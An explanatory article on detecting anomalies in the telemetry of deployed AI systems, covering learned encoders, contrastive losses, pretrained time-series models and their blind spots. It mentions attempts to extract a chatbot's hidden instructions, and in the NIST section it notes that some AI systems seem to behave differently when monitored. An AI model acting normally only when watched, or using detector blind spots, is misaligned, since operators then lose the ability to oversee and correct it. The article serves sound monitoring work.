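# Anomaly detection in the telemetry of deployed AI systems with learned representations

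## Telemetry from deployed AI systems and what counts as an anomaly

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that depart from what is normal for a system. Engineers use it on servers, water plants and spacecraft, where counters and sensors produce far more readings than a person can review. Companies that run AI systems, such as a chatbot on a shop's website, have the same problem. A deployed AI system produces a continuous record of its operation, called telemetry, and its operator wants an alert when that record starts to look unusual.

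Detectors with learned representations use a neural network trained on unlabelled telemetry. The network turns each stretch of telemetry into a short list of numbers, placing stretches of ordinary operation close together. A new stretch that lands far from them is a candidate for an alert.

Conventional software monitoring tracks how fast a service responds and how many errors it returns. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, explains that this is not enough for machine learning because a system can stay online and return well-formed responses while their quality falls.

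### From records to a matrix

Telemetry consists mostly of metrics, logs and traces. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting and exporting such data, describes a metric as a runtime measurement, a log as the record of an event, and a trace as the path of a request through an application. For the shop's chatbot, the number of requests in the last minute is a metric. A line recording that a filter blocked a reply at 14:03:07 is a log entry. A trace follows one customer's question through the document search and the language model and back to the web page, and each timed step is a span.

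A detector for numerical data needs all this as columns of numbers. Suppose the operator computes four quantities every minute:

- request rate, in requests per minute
- latency, the average number of seconds from question to finished answer
- output tokens, the average length of an answer in tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes
- refusal rate, the share of questions that the model declines to answer

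Each of these is a channel. The request rate is already recorded as a metric, while latency comes from the traces and refusals must be counted from the logs. One hour of readings is a table with 60 rows and 4 columns. In general, a window of $T$ time steps across $D$ channels is a matrix $X \in \mathbb{R}^{T \times D}$, where $X_{t,d}$ is the reading of channel $d$ at time step $t$.

Suppose a chatbot gets about 300 requests a minute at noon on a normal weekday and 20 at three in the morning. Latency stays between 2 and 4 seconds, answers average 250 to 500 tokens, and the model refuses 1 to 3 percent of questions.

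### Point, contextual, collective and joint anomalies

*Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (Alves, Pinho and Gouveia, 2026) starts from a division of anomalies into three types that goes back to a 2009 survey by Chandola and colleagues. A point anomaly is a reading far outside the usual values, such as a minute in which latency jumps to 40 seconds. A contextual anomaly is a reading that would be normal at another time. For example, 300 requests a minute is ordinary at noon but unusual at three in the morning. A collective anomaly is a sequence that is abnormal even though each reading in it may look normal. A request rate that stays at exactly 140 for fifty minutes is anomalous because real traffic fluctuates, and the cause is probably a stuck counter or a script.

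Authors use the terms "contextual" and "collective" inconsistently. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) notes that "contextual" means short segments of neighbouring points to some and seasonal points to others. For building a detector, the exact border between contextual and collective anomalies matters less than being able to detect them. Neither kind is visible when readings are examined one at a time, so detectors usually score whole windows.

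Now take a few minutes in which answers average 480 tokens and latency averages 2.1 seconds. Both figures are within their usual range. But a language model produces its tokens one after another, so long answers normally take longer, and these long answers arrived unusually fast. Perhaps a faulty cache is handing customers stored answers to other people's questions, or the model's provider has switched to a smaller model without telling anyone. Alves and colleagues call this an inter-metric anomaly: the relationship between channels changes although each channel looks normal alone. (Confusingly, *Do Deep Neural Networks Contribute to Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2022) files the same case under contextual anomalies.)

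Multivariate detection, which reads channels together, can catch anomalies that separate limits miss. Suppose answer length has a mean of 375 tokens and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 70, while latency has a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.6. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation puts both channels on a common scale, where answers of 480 tokens score +1.5 and a latency of 2.1 seconds scores −1.5. Neither reading exceeds a limit of three standard deviations. But if the two channels normally have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the scaled readings has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{2(1-0.9)} \approx 0.45$. The observed difference is 3, which is 6.7 standard deviations from zero.

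It is much less clear how often such cases occur in practice. *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate* (Pinet, Cumin and colleagues, 2026) compares each labelled anomaly in eight public test collections with the 300 normal time steps before it. It checks whether any single channel moved by more than three standard deviations and whether the correlations between channels changed. Of the 373 anomalies long enough for both checks, none showed a change in correlations alone. The method did correctly identify such anomalies in synthetic data where every channel kept its usual distribution and only the relationship between channels changed. On that data, models that read the channels jointly succeeded, while models that processed them separately did no better than guessing.

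Their single-channel check is easy to satisfy because one extreme reading in any channel is enough. In a collection with 38 independent, normally distributed channels, about one time step in ten would satisfy it by chance. Their second measure is stronger evidence: on six of the eight collections, at least half of the anomalies had some channel out of range for 89 percent or more of their duration. The collections come from water systems, spacecraft, servers and solar weather, and none come from an AI service. Joint anomalies do occur, but the standard benchmarks provide no evidence that they are common.

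### Anomaly, failure, attack and drift

A telemetry window is anomalous if it differs from earlier windows. An anomaly does not necessarily mean that the service is failing or that someone intends to harm it, and anomalies coincide with these problems less often than an operator might want.

Suppose a newspaper recommends the shop one evening, and ten times the usual number of people turn up. The spike is only an anomaly, since the servers cope and everyone gets a good answer. *Unsupervised Feature Construction for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2025) gives a similar example from the power grid, where a snowstorm increases electricity consumption.

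A failure can leave the telemetry unchanged. If the chatbot starts quoting the wrong delivery charge, its answers are as long and as fast as before and it refuses no more often, so all four channels look normal while customers get false information.

Whether activity counts as an attack depends on the person's intent. Suppose someone sends the chatbot twenty polite messages a day to try to make it reveal its hidden instructions, and it never does. This is an attack even though the system hasn't failed, and twenty messages among tens of thousands don't noticeably change any telemetry channel.

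Drift is a lasting change in normal behaviour after the detector's training. For example, over six months customers come to trust the chatbot with harder questions, and the average answer grows from 375 tokens to 450. The service is working properly, and no week looks unusual compared with the one before. A detector trained in January may still flag much of July's telemetry because it was trained on shorter answers.

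Drift has a second meaning in the model-monitoring literature. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, $P(x_{old}) \neq P(x_{new})$, from concept drift, a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the relation between an input and its correct answer. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, customers may ask the same question as before, but the old answer is now wrong. The chatbot's telemetry may not show this change.

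Conversely, one signal can have several causes. Leest and colleagues describe a model that predicts which customers will leave a website, and an alert triggered by a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. A marketing campaign for older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how young people behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the input, in which case someone has to repair the pipeline. The engineer can't tell which from the statistics of the drop alone, and has to check error logs, the campaign calendar and the market.

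### Why labels are scarce and fixed limits fall short

Operators rarely have enough windows labeled normal or anomalous to train a classifier as a detector. Somebody has to read conversations to judge whether the answers were good, and at 300 requests a minute the shop's chatbot handles 18,000 an hour. Outside feedback comes late, if at all. A customer who got the wrong return date may complain three weeks later or never. Leest and colleagues describe many deployed models as running with delayed and partial feedback. Existing labels also cover only past incidents, and the next one may not resemble any of them.

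The operator does have plenty of unlabelled telemetry, most of it presumably normal, so the detector learns from that. If the training data contain anomalies that nobody spotted, which researchers call contamination, the detector may learn to treat them as normal.

Fixed limits need no training. An operator can set alerts for latency above 10 seconds or a refusal rate above 5 percent, and each alert shows which channel caused it. Naveed and colleagues found that setting thresholds was among the most widely reported techniques in their review, and Pinet and colleagues' results suggest that simple limits would catch many anomalies.

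Fixed limits handle context poorly. A limit on the request rate must be high enough to allow the noon peak, so it also allows 300 requests a minute at night. The operator can write separate limits for each hour, for weekends and for sales, but these still won't catch the flat line at 140 or the long answers that came too fast.

False alarms also add up across channels. If each of 40 channels has a limit that normal data cross in only 0.1 percent of minutes, and the channels vary independently, at least one channel crosses its limit in $1 - 0.999^{40}$, or 3.9 percent, of minutes. That is about 56 alerts on a normal day. Leest and colleagues report that practitioners complain that badly calibrated thresholds produce so many alerts that people stop reading them. The rules are often based on one engineer's judgement and recorded in chat messages or private notes, so they are hard to revise when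 normal behaviour drifts.

### Encoder, score and threshold

An encoder is a trained network $f$ that maps a window $X$ to a vector $z = f(X)$ in $\mathbb{R}^k$, called the window's embedding. For the chatbot, $f$ might compress the 240 readings of an hour into 32 numbers after self-supervised training, which uses a task built from the unlabelled data itself.

An anomaly score $s(X)$ is a number that is higher for more unusual windows. A simple choice is the distance from $z$ to the nearest embedding of a normal training window. Alves and colleagues give a more general form, the dissimilarity between a window and a model's output for it, which also fits detectors that reconstruct or predict the readings. The system raises an alert when $s(X)$ exceeds the threshold $\delta$.

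We judge the alerts by counting the anomalous windows that the detector flags ($A$) and misses ($M$), and the normal windows that it flags ($F$) and does not flag ($N$).

- False alarm rate: $F/(F+N)$, the share of normal windows that raise an alert.
- Recall: $A/(A+M)$, the share of anomalous windows that the detector flags.
- Precision: $A/(A+F)$, the share of alerts that are real anomalies.

If the hour-long window slides forward a minute at a time, a day contains 1,440 windows. Suppose 10 are anomalous, and the detector flags 8 of them along with 14 of the 1,430 normal ones. Recall is 80 percent and the false alarm rate is about 1 percent, but only 8 of the 22 alerts are correct, a precision of 36 percent, because normal windows far outnumber anomalous ones. Lowering $\delta$ can raise both recall and the number of false alarms.

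### What NIST found about monitoring deployed AI

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on a review of 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. The first two workshops brought together 33 experts from federal agencies and 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the third, with NIST's AI Consortium, had 157 attendees. The report sorts its findings into six categories of monitoring. The last column of the table below applies each category to the shop's chatbot.

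| Category | What operators measure | In the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct delivery charges |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Request rate, latency |
| Human factors | The quality and transparency of people's dealings with the system | Whether customers understand the answers |
| Security | Where attackers and misusers could get in | Attempts to extract hidden instructions |
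| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Handling of personal data |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Effects on shoppers as a group |

Nobody recorded the workshops, so the remarks in the report are anonymous and come from notes. The counts show how often people raised a topic, which is a weak guide to how much it matters. The literature search ended in June 2025. The report is still useful as a list of what practitioners find hard, and a good part of that list concerns detection.

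Under functionality, attendees asked how to establish a baseline of normal performance and how far a system may deviate from it before someone intervenes. These questions correspond to choosing the training data and the threshold $\delta$. Attendees also raised drift and the lack of reliable correct answers to check outputs against. Under operations, Rao and colleagues report fragmented logging, in which the parts of a large service keep separate records that are difficult to combine. This is a serious obstacle to multivariate detection, because nobody can compare latency with answer length unless both are in the same window and aligned by minute. Attendees also thought that operators make too little use of their telemetry as evidence of how people use a system.

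The security entry differs from the others because some AI systems seem to behave differently when monitored. If a model acts normally whenever it is monitored, its telemetry contains very little unusual behaviour for a detector to find.

Better detectors would help with several of these problems, but they would not address one attendee's concern that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

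## How an encoder learns normal behaviour without labels

An encoder starts with random weights, so its embeddings at first carry no useful information about whether a window is normal. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does some task. In self-supervised training, the task might be to fill in a reading that engineers have hidden. Engineers rely on the network doing the task well for ordinary telemetry and badly for everything else. Each of the common tasks implies its own definition of normal and leaves a particular kind of anomaly undetected.

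### Reconstructing the window

An autoencoder joins the encoder $f$ to a second network, the decoder $g$, which tries to rebuild the window from its embedding. The loss is the squared difference between the window and the rebuilt version:

$$L = \lVert X - g(f(X)) \rVert^2$$

The embedding holds far fewer numbers than the window, so the two networks can't copy the readings and have to exploit regularities in them. *Decomposition-based multi-scale transformer framework for time series anomaly detection* (Zhang and Luo, 2025) describes the corresponding detection rule, which is to train the model to reconstruct normal samples accurately and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of an anomaly.

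A very small autoencoder for the chatbot's answer length and latency shows where the rule works and where it fails. The two readings are again on their common scale, with a correlation of 0.9. If $f$ and $g$ are linear and the embedding is a single number, the lowest loss comes from storing the average of the two readings and returning it for both. The long answers that arrived too fast have readings of +1.5 and −1.5, which average to 0. The decoder returns 0 for both, and the squared error is 4.5, compared with 0.1 for an average normal minute, so the autoencoder detects this anomaly well.

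Now suppose that both channels rise by six standard deviations, to an answer length of 795 tokens and a latency of 6.6 seconds. The average is 6 and the decoder returns 6 for both channels, so the error is zero. The autoencoder has learned that longer answers take longer, and this minute fits that pattern exactly, even though both values are extreme. A fixed limit on either channel would have caught it. Larger autoencoders can fail in the same way, and widening the embedding makes this failure easier. Once the embedding has as many numbers as the window, the network can copy any input, including anomalies. The right width is hard to determine without labelled anomalies.

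Zhang and Luo also object to the squared error. Real telemetry is noisy, and a random latency spike with an error of 10 counts as much as a hundred readings with an error of 1. The network may then use its capacity to fit noise.

### Predicting the next event, or a hidden one

A forecaster predicts the next reading from only the last $w$ time steps. Its loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the actual reading, so a reading counts as normal if it is close to the forecast from the preceding steps.

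For logs the prediction is a choice from a list. A program called a log parser first reduces each message to a template by removing the parts that vary, so that "answered request 8841 in 2 seconds" becomes template number 12, "answered request * in * seconds". The network then assigns a probability to each possible next template, and the loss for the template $e_{t+1}$ that really came next is

$$L = -\log p(e_{t+1} \mid e_1, \dots, e_t)$$

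An event predicted with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.1, while one predicted with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. DeepLog (2017) popularised this approach. As Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) explain in *K4*, it trains a recurrent network on normal sequences and raises an alert when the actual event isn't among the $k$ most probable ones. This rule is fairly permissive, since with 16 templates and a $k$ of 5, almost a third of the templates would raise no alert at any given step.

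LogBERT (2021) uses a training task from the language model BERT. It hides some events in a sequence and predicts them from the events before and after them. The loss has the same form, with the rest of the sequence as the context.

Both methods depend on the parser, which discards information. *ContraLog* (Dietz, Klede and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of voltage readings of 9 V and 12 V, which may have the same template. Log messages for a chatbot's answers after 2 seconds and after 90 seconds may also share a template.

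Prediction can also miss long-lasting anomalies. If a service has written the same error message for an hour, the best prediction for the next message is that error message, and the loss is small. Dietz and colleagues warn that this can happen even with a message type that never appeared in training.

### Training around a centre

LogBERT has a second term in its loss, which draws the embeddings of normal sequences into a small sphere. This is one-class training, and the best-known neural method that uses it alone is Deep SVDD (Deep Support Vector Data Description). It picks a centre $c$ in the embedding space and minimises the average squared distance of the $n$ training windows from it:

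$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert f(X_i) - c \rVert^2$$

An input counts as normal if its representation is close to $c$. This method is attractive because the training loss is also the anomaly score, so it doesn't rely on performance at some other task carrying over to anomaly detection.

An encoder that outputs $c$ for every window reduces the loss in this formula to zero but detects nothing. Designers prevent this either by restricting the network, for example by removing the constant terms that would let it produce the same output for every input, or by adding another training task. LogBERT adds the task of predicting hidden events, which an encoder with a constant output can't do.

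A milder version of the problem remains, because the loss falls whenever the encoder discards a feature that varies among normal windows. The chatbot's request rate normally differs between night and noon, so training favours an encoder that ignores it. That encoder may then place a night window with noon traffic right next to the centre.

### Contrastive learning and the InfoNCE loss

Contrastive learning compares embeddings with one another instead of with a fixed centre. Each training step takes an anchor, a positive that should lie near it, and several negatives that should lie far from it. The choice of pairs largely decides what the detector notices, but the loss has the same form whichever pairs the designer picks. The most common one, InfoNCE, dates from 2018:

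$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s_+/\tau)}{\exp(s_+/\tau) + \sum_{j} \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

Here $s_+$ is the anchor's similarity to the positive, and $s_j$ is its similarity to negative $j$. Similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the fraction. The fraction is the probability the encoder assigns to the positive, and not one of the negatives, belonging with the anchor.

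Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.9, two negatives have 0.2 and 0.1, and the temperature is 0.1. Dividing by the temperature gives 9, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 8,103, 7.4 and 2.7, so the positive's share is 8,103 out of 8,113, or 99.88 percent. The loss is $-\log 0.9988$, about 0.001, so training on this example barely changes the encoder. If all three similarities were equal, the share would be one third and the loss about 1.1.

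At a temperature of 1, the same similarities give the positive a share of only 51 percent and a loss of 0.67, so training would keep pushing the negatives away. The temperature also controls how much the loss concentrates on the most confusing negatives. At a temperature of 0.1, raising the first negative's similarity from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the loss from 0.001 to 0.31, nearly all of it due to that one negative.

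After contrastive training, a window counts as normal if its embedding lies among those of normal training windows. An anomaly can go undetected if it affects a feature that wasn't needed to tell positives from negatives during training. For example, if the request rate alone is enough to identify the positive every time, the loss will be near zero and the embedding may contain no information about the refusal rate.

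### TS2Vec, an embedding for every time step

TS2Vec (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is the standard contrastive encoder for time series. It gives each time step its own embedding, which also reflects the surrounding time steps.

Training starts by cutting two overlapping stretches out of the same series. In each stretch, a linear layer turns the readings from all channels at each time step into a hidden vector, and a random mask blanks out some of these vectors. A stack of dilated convolutions, which combine each time step with others at wider and wider intervals, then produces the embeddings. Each time step in the overlap now has two embeddings, made with different surroundings and different masks, and these form a positive pair. *TS2Vec-Ensemble* (2025) points out that this way of choosing pairs has the advantage of not assuming that a series keeps its meaning when distorted.

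Write $a_{i,t}$ and $b_{i,t}$ for the two embeddings of minute $t$ in series $i$. The first part of the loss is InfoNCE with the other minutes of the same series as negatives, using the plain product of two embeddings as the similarity:

$$\ell_{\text{time}} = -\log \frac{\exp(a_{i,t} \cdot b_{i,t})}{\exp(a_{i,t} \cdot b_{i,t}) + \sum_{s \neq t} \left[\exp(a_{i,t} \cdot a_{i,s}) + \exp(a_{i,t} \cdot b_{i,s})\right]}$$

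The second part has the same form but takes its negatives from the same minute in other series. If the overlap lasts 60 minutes and a training batch holds 8 series, each anchor has 118 negatives in the first part and 14 in the second.

TS2Vec then repeats this at coarser scales, which is why Yue and colleagues call the training hierarchical. It merges neighbouring time steps in pairs, keeping the larger value in each coordinate, and computes the loss again. Sixty time steps become 30, then 15, 7, 3 and 1. *Turning TS2Vec into a Foundation Model for Time Series Classification* (2026) observes that the finer scales train the encoder to distinguish both time steps and series, while the coarsest scale, which has one vector per series, can only train it to distinguish series.

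TS2Vec embeds a whole window by taking the largest value of each coordinate over all time steps, which yields one vector of 320 numbers. This can hide short anomalies, because a strange minute changes the vector only if it pushes some coordinate above its highest value in the other 59 minutes. The embeddings of single time steps are better for finding brief faults.

Yue and colleagues tested the encoder mostly on classification, using 154 datasets. They also report better results than earlier methods in forecasting and anomaly detection.

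### ContraLog and log messages without templates

ContraLog applies InfoNCE to logs without using a parser. One network, the message encoder, turns the raw text of each log message into an embedding $E_j$. A second network, the sequence encoder, receives the embeddings of a whole sequence with 15 percent of them hidden, and predicts an embedding $\hat{E}_j$ for each hidden message. In the loss, $\hat{E}_j$ is the anchor, the true $E_j$ is the positive, and the other hidden messages in the batch are the negatives. Dietz and colleagues also compute the loss in the opposite direction, from true to predicted embeddings, and average the two. The task resembles LogBERT's, but the model predicts a point in a continuous space instead of a template number, so a prediction close to the true embedding is penalised less than a distant one.

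From the logs of a distributed file system, the message encoder learned to group messages roughly by template, much as a parser does, but it also separated messages with the same template when their values differed. For example, confirmations for full-size blocks of data formed different clusters from confirmations for smaller blocks.

In one case, messages confirming that the system had served a block overlapped with messages reporting an exception while serving one, although an operator would certainly want to tell them apart. The two appear in the same places in a sequence, so the training task does little to separate them.

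The evaluation used three public log collections. HDFS comes from the Hadoop file system, while BGL and Thunderbird come from supercomputers. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, in percent.

| | HDFS | BGL | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 11.2 million | 4.7 million | 211.2 million |
| Templates found by a parser | 16 | 155 | 4,282 |
| ContraLog | 83.1 | 96.9 | 97.4 |
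| LogBERT | 78.3 | 90.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepLog | 75.6 | 85.0 | 91.9 |
| LogBERT, ContraLog's conditions | 55.5 | 53.5 | 76.7 |
| DeepLog, ContraLog's conditions | 52.6 | 70.9 | 87.5 |

In the rows above the last two, LogBERT and DeepLog used a parser that had already processed the entire collection, including the test period, and they could discard short sequences. They did much worse in the last two rows, where they had neither advantage. This suggests that dependence on the parser is a handicap when a system starts writing new kinds of messages.

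On HDFS, though, a much simpler method did at least as well as both old ones. A one-class support vector machine, a classical technique that draws a boundary around normal data, reached 79.0 using only how often each template occurred. It needed some labelled sequences to tune its settings. For these logs, the order of messages seems to matter less than which messages are present.

ContraLog combines scores based on a message's distance from its prediction with scores based on its distance from the nearest normal training message. On BGL, the prediction scores alone reached an F1 of at most 37, while the largest nearest-message distance in a sequence reached 97 without using context. Results on Thunderbird were similar. Anomalies in these two datasets mostly contain messages that are unusual on their own, so the results are good evidence for the message encoder but little evidence about sequence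 learning. Context clearly helped on only one of the three datasets, HDFS, where ContraLog also performed worst.

Half of the test sequences were anomalous, compared with 2.9 percent of the full HDFS collection. With the same recall and false alarm rate, ContraLog's precision on the full collection would fall from 94 percent to about 32 percent.

The method also assumes clean training data. When Dietz and colleagues added anomalous sequences to the HDFS training set, F1 fell to 73.5 at 3 percent contamination and 62.1 at 5 percent.

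Training took 18 to 36 hours on one graphics card for each collection. Chen and colleagues question whether an operator needs to train an encoder on logs at all. They passed the same three log collections through six off-the-shelf text representations, from simple word statistics to recent language-model embeddings, and trained only a small detector on top, which took less than four seconds. Their best configurations reached F1 scores of about 99 on all three collections. Those scores were selected from roughly 121,000 runs under a different test procedure, so they don't show that the approach beats ContraLog. The results do suggest that general-purpose text encoders already capture much of what distinguishes log messages.

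### Encoders pretrained on other systems' telemetry

Ready-made encoders now exist for metrics too. A time-series foundation model is a large network trained on a large number of series so that others can apply it to new series without further training, or "zero-shot". These models learn from familiar tasks. According to *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026), Google's TimesFM learned by forecasting, and MOMENT, another widely used model, learned by reconstructing masked stretches of a series.

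Toto, from the monitoring company Datadog, is the model closest to the telemetry of a deployed AI system. Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025) presented it in *This Time is Different*, together with BOOM, a benchmark of 350 million readings across 2,807 series from Datadog's own systems. The first Toto had 151 million parameters and trained on such telemetry, public datasets and synthetic series.

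Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Toto 2.0*. It comes in five sizes from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on 5 trillion data points, 42.5 percent of them Datadog telemetry and the rest synthetic. The network looks both along time and across channels. During training it fills in hidden stretches of a series, and for each future time step it predicts nine quantiles, the values that 10, 20 and up to 90 percent of outcomes should stay below. The loss for quantile level $q$, with prediction $\hat{y}_q$ and actual reading $y$, is

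$$L_q = \begin{cases} q\,(y - \hat{y}_q) & \text{if } y \geq \hat{y}_q \\ (1-q)\,(\hat{y}_q - y) & \text{if } y < \hat{y}_q \end{cases}$$

For the 90 percent quantile of latency, a reading one second above the prediction adds 0.9 to the training loss, and a reading one second below adds 0.1. The prediction therefore settles at a level that latency exceeds about a tenth of the time. This suits monitoring because the forecast includes a range of ordinary values.

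On BOOM, the largest Toto 2.0 model had an average rank of 3.9 for its probabilistic forecasts, against 6.9 for the first Toto and 7.4 for Chronos-2. Datadog built both Toto 2.0 and BOOM, but Toto 2.0 also took the top three places on TIME, an outside benchmark made from datasets that earlier work had rarely used. These scores measure forecasting, and a model that forecasts better may not detect anomalies better.

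A pretrained model mostly saves the work needed to start monitoring. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, write that industrial users tend to lack enough data, a pipeline for cleaning it, and people who know how to train models. A pretrained forecaster can start monitoring a new chatbot's latency on the day it launches, when the chatbot has no history to learn from.

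It is less clear how much of a system's behaviour the pretrained embeddings retain. In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) fitted linear classifiers to the internal vectors of the first Toto and compared them with models trained from scratch on raw windows. The classifiers using Toto's vectors were better at identifying how often a metric had been sampled (F1 scores of 0.77 against 0.63) and slightly better at identifying its type, but much worse at identifying roughly how many channels a series had (0.47 against 0.96).

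### Whether pretraining beats one's own data

Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026) report the clearest negative result in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*. They used TimesFM without further training on SWaT, a benchmark of 51 channels from a water treatment plant. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, fitted on TimesFM's embeddings of the plant's normal data reached an F1 of 0.48. Published scores on the same benchmark are 0.79 for a single transformer block trained on the plant's data and 0.83 for PCA error, the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder like the two-channel one above.

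Their forecasting experiment helps to explain the gap. TimesFM's prediction error rose sharply when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but was close to zero in between. The model forecasts from the last 100 time steps, and once these all lie inside the anomaly, it predicts the anomalous behaviour as accurately as it predicted the normal behaviour before. PCA error is always measured against the same description of the plant's normal week, so a lasting anomaly keeps its high score. An untuned forecaster can judge behaviour only against the recent past. If the chatbot's provider switched to a smaller model without notice, such a detector could flag the switch and then stop flagging anything, even with the smaller model still in use.

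Uray and colleagues tested one model on one benchmark with one outlier detector. They mention a rival method, ChronosAD, that got strong results using embeddings from a different pretrained model. *RATFM* (2025) also found that untuned foundation models outperformed the other existing methods in its comparison.

Models pretrained specifically for anomaly detection look more promising than forecasters. *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) presents TimeRCD, which learned from synthetic data and came first in 35 of 64 comparisons with detectors trained on the target data. Its developers chose those comparisons, and a simple moving variance did about as well on several datasets. But TimeRCD also did well in a later paper on a competing method, *Anlu* (2026). Across ten single-channel benchmarks, its average rank on one F1 measure was 2.6, compared with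 9.7 for the pretrained forecaster Time-MoE.

Zero-shot results also need caution because the models may have been trained on the test data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a count in which only about 6 percent of the 401 datasets used to evaluate such models had never been in any model's training data.

Pretraining doesn't reliably beat training on one's own telemetry, and for lasting anomalies the operator's normal history seems hard to replace. A reasonable compromise is to start with a pretrained model and compare it with a simple baseline such as PCA error once a few weeks of telemetry exist. *Retrieval Over Training* (Panourgias, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pretrained embeddings to find labelled series that resemble a new one, then chooses the detector that worked best on those. This beat selection methods that need training.

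There is little evidence for AI services in particular. Khwaja and colleagues say Toto 2.0's real training data consists of processor and memory use, request latency, error rates and similar infrastructure signals. A chatbot's latency fits that description, but its refusal rate and answer length probably don't.

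## Positive pairs: the variation a detector should ignore

When designers choose positive pairs for a contrastive encoder, they choose which differences between windows it should ignore. The loss falls as the embeddings of the two windows in a pair move together, so training pushes the encoder to discard whatever distinguishes them. This helps when the difference doesn't matter, as with random noise in latency. But if an anomaly consists of the same difference, the detector will miss it.

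Suppose the designer makes positives with a change $t$, such as doubling every latency reading, and training succeeds completely, so that $f(t(X)) = f(X)$ for every normal window $X$. Then a fault doubles the chatbot's latency for an hour. The telemetry shows $t(X)$ where it would have shown $X$, and since the anomaly score depends only on the embedding,

$$s(t(X)) = s(X) \leq \delta$$

Lowering the threshold $\delta$ doesn't help, because any value that catches the fault also flags the normal window.

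### How much the encoder really discards

Training rarely succeeds that completely. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) proves, under certain assumptions, that if altered copies of an example have different embeddings, replacing those embeddings with their average lowers the contrastive loss. But this incentive to discard the difference can become very small. In the earlier InfoNCE example, where the positive had a similarity of 0.9 and the temperature was 0.1, raising the similarity to 1 lowers the loss only from 0.0012 to 0.0005.

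Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on images in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*. They trained one encoder without rotated copies as positives and another with them, then fitted a linear classifier on each to predict which of four orientations an image was in. Accuracy was 61.1 percent without the rotated copies and 43.3 percent with them, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The encoder trained with rotated copies had lost much of the information about rotation, but not all of it.

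*Feature Dropout* (2022) argues that invariance can't fully explain why altered copies help. Researchers routinely shift the colours of training images, although colour is needed to identify bird species. If they wanted complete invariance to colour, they could convert every image to greyscale, but they usually don't. So an operator should use the equation above as a guide to possible blind spots, and then measure them.

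Xiao and colleagues also offer a remedy, a network with several outputs on top of a shared encoder. One output treats all rotated copies as positives. Another treats only copies with the same rotation as positives and the rest as negatives, so the shared encoder has to retain information about rotation. Its accuracy at recognising rotation was 65.2 percent. A telemetry encoder could treat latency the same way, though the experiment covered only images.

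### Windows from other times

The simplest positive for a window is another window from about the same time, on the assumption that behaviour changes slowly. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (Choi, Yi and colleagues, 2024) checks this assumption with the augmented Dickey-Fuller test, which tests whether a series is stationary, meaning roughly that it keeps returning to a stable level. The method widens the neighbourhood around the original window until the test no longer indicates stationarity, then takes positives from the widest neighbourhood that passes.

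Choosing positives by closeness in time can fail at the start of an incident. Suppose positives for an hour-long window may lie up to 30 minutes away, and the chatbot starts to malfunction at 14:00. The window from 13:00 to 14:00 is normal, but half of its neighbour from 13:30 to 14:30 belongs to the incident. Training on this pair pulls together windows that show different behaviour. Yue and colleagues warn that anomalies produce such false positive pairs, and *A Survey on Time-Series Pre-Trained Models* (2023) makes the same point about sudden shifts in pattern.

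The damage is probably small if incidents are rare. With one incident a week, about 60 of the 10,080 anchors could receive such a neighbour, 30 normal anchors at the incident's start and 30 at its end. Choi and colleagues also remove outlying readings before training, which should remove the most obvious incidents. A more lasting effect of neighbouring positives is that the encoder learns to ignore slow change. If latency climbs from 3 to 6 seconds over five hours, windows half an hour apart differ by only 0.3 seconds, and the detector may not react until the latency itself is unusual.

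Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HCL-MTSAD*, also pair windows of the same channel from entirely different periods, which assumes that each process has only one operating mode. They consider this reasonable for industrial plants, in contrast to IT systems, and advise users to disable such pairs where the assumption fails. It clearly fails for the chatbot, whose traffic differs greatly between noon and night. An encoder trained on noon–night pairs would tend to ignore the level of traffic, a blind spot that one-class training can also produce.

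### The same minute in two contexts

TS2Vec avoids most of these assumptions by using two embeddings of the same minute, with different surroundings and masks, as a positive pair. *T-Rep* (2023) points out that this suits series whose distribution changes over time. The pairs also preserve magnitude, so a latency of 6 seconds is 6 seconds in both views unless a mask covers it.

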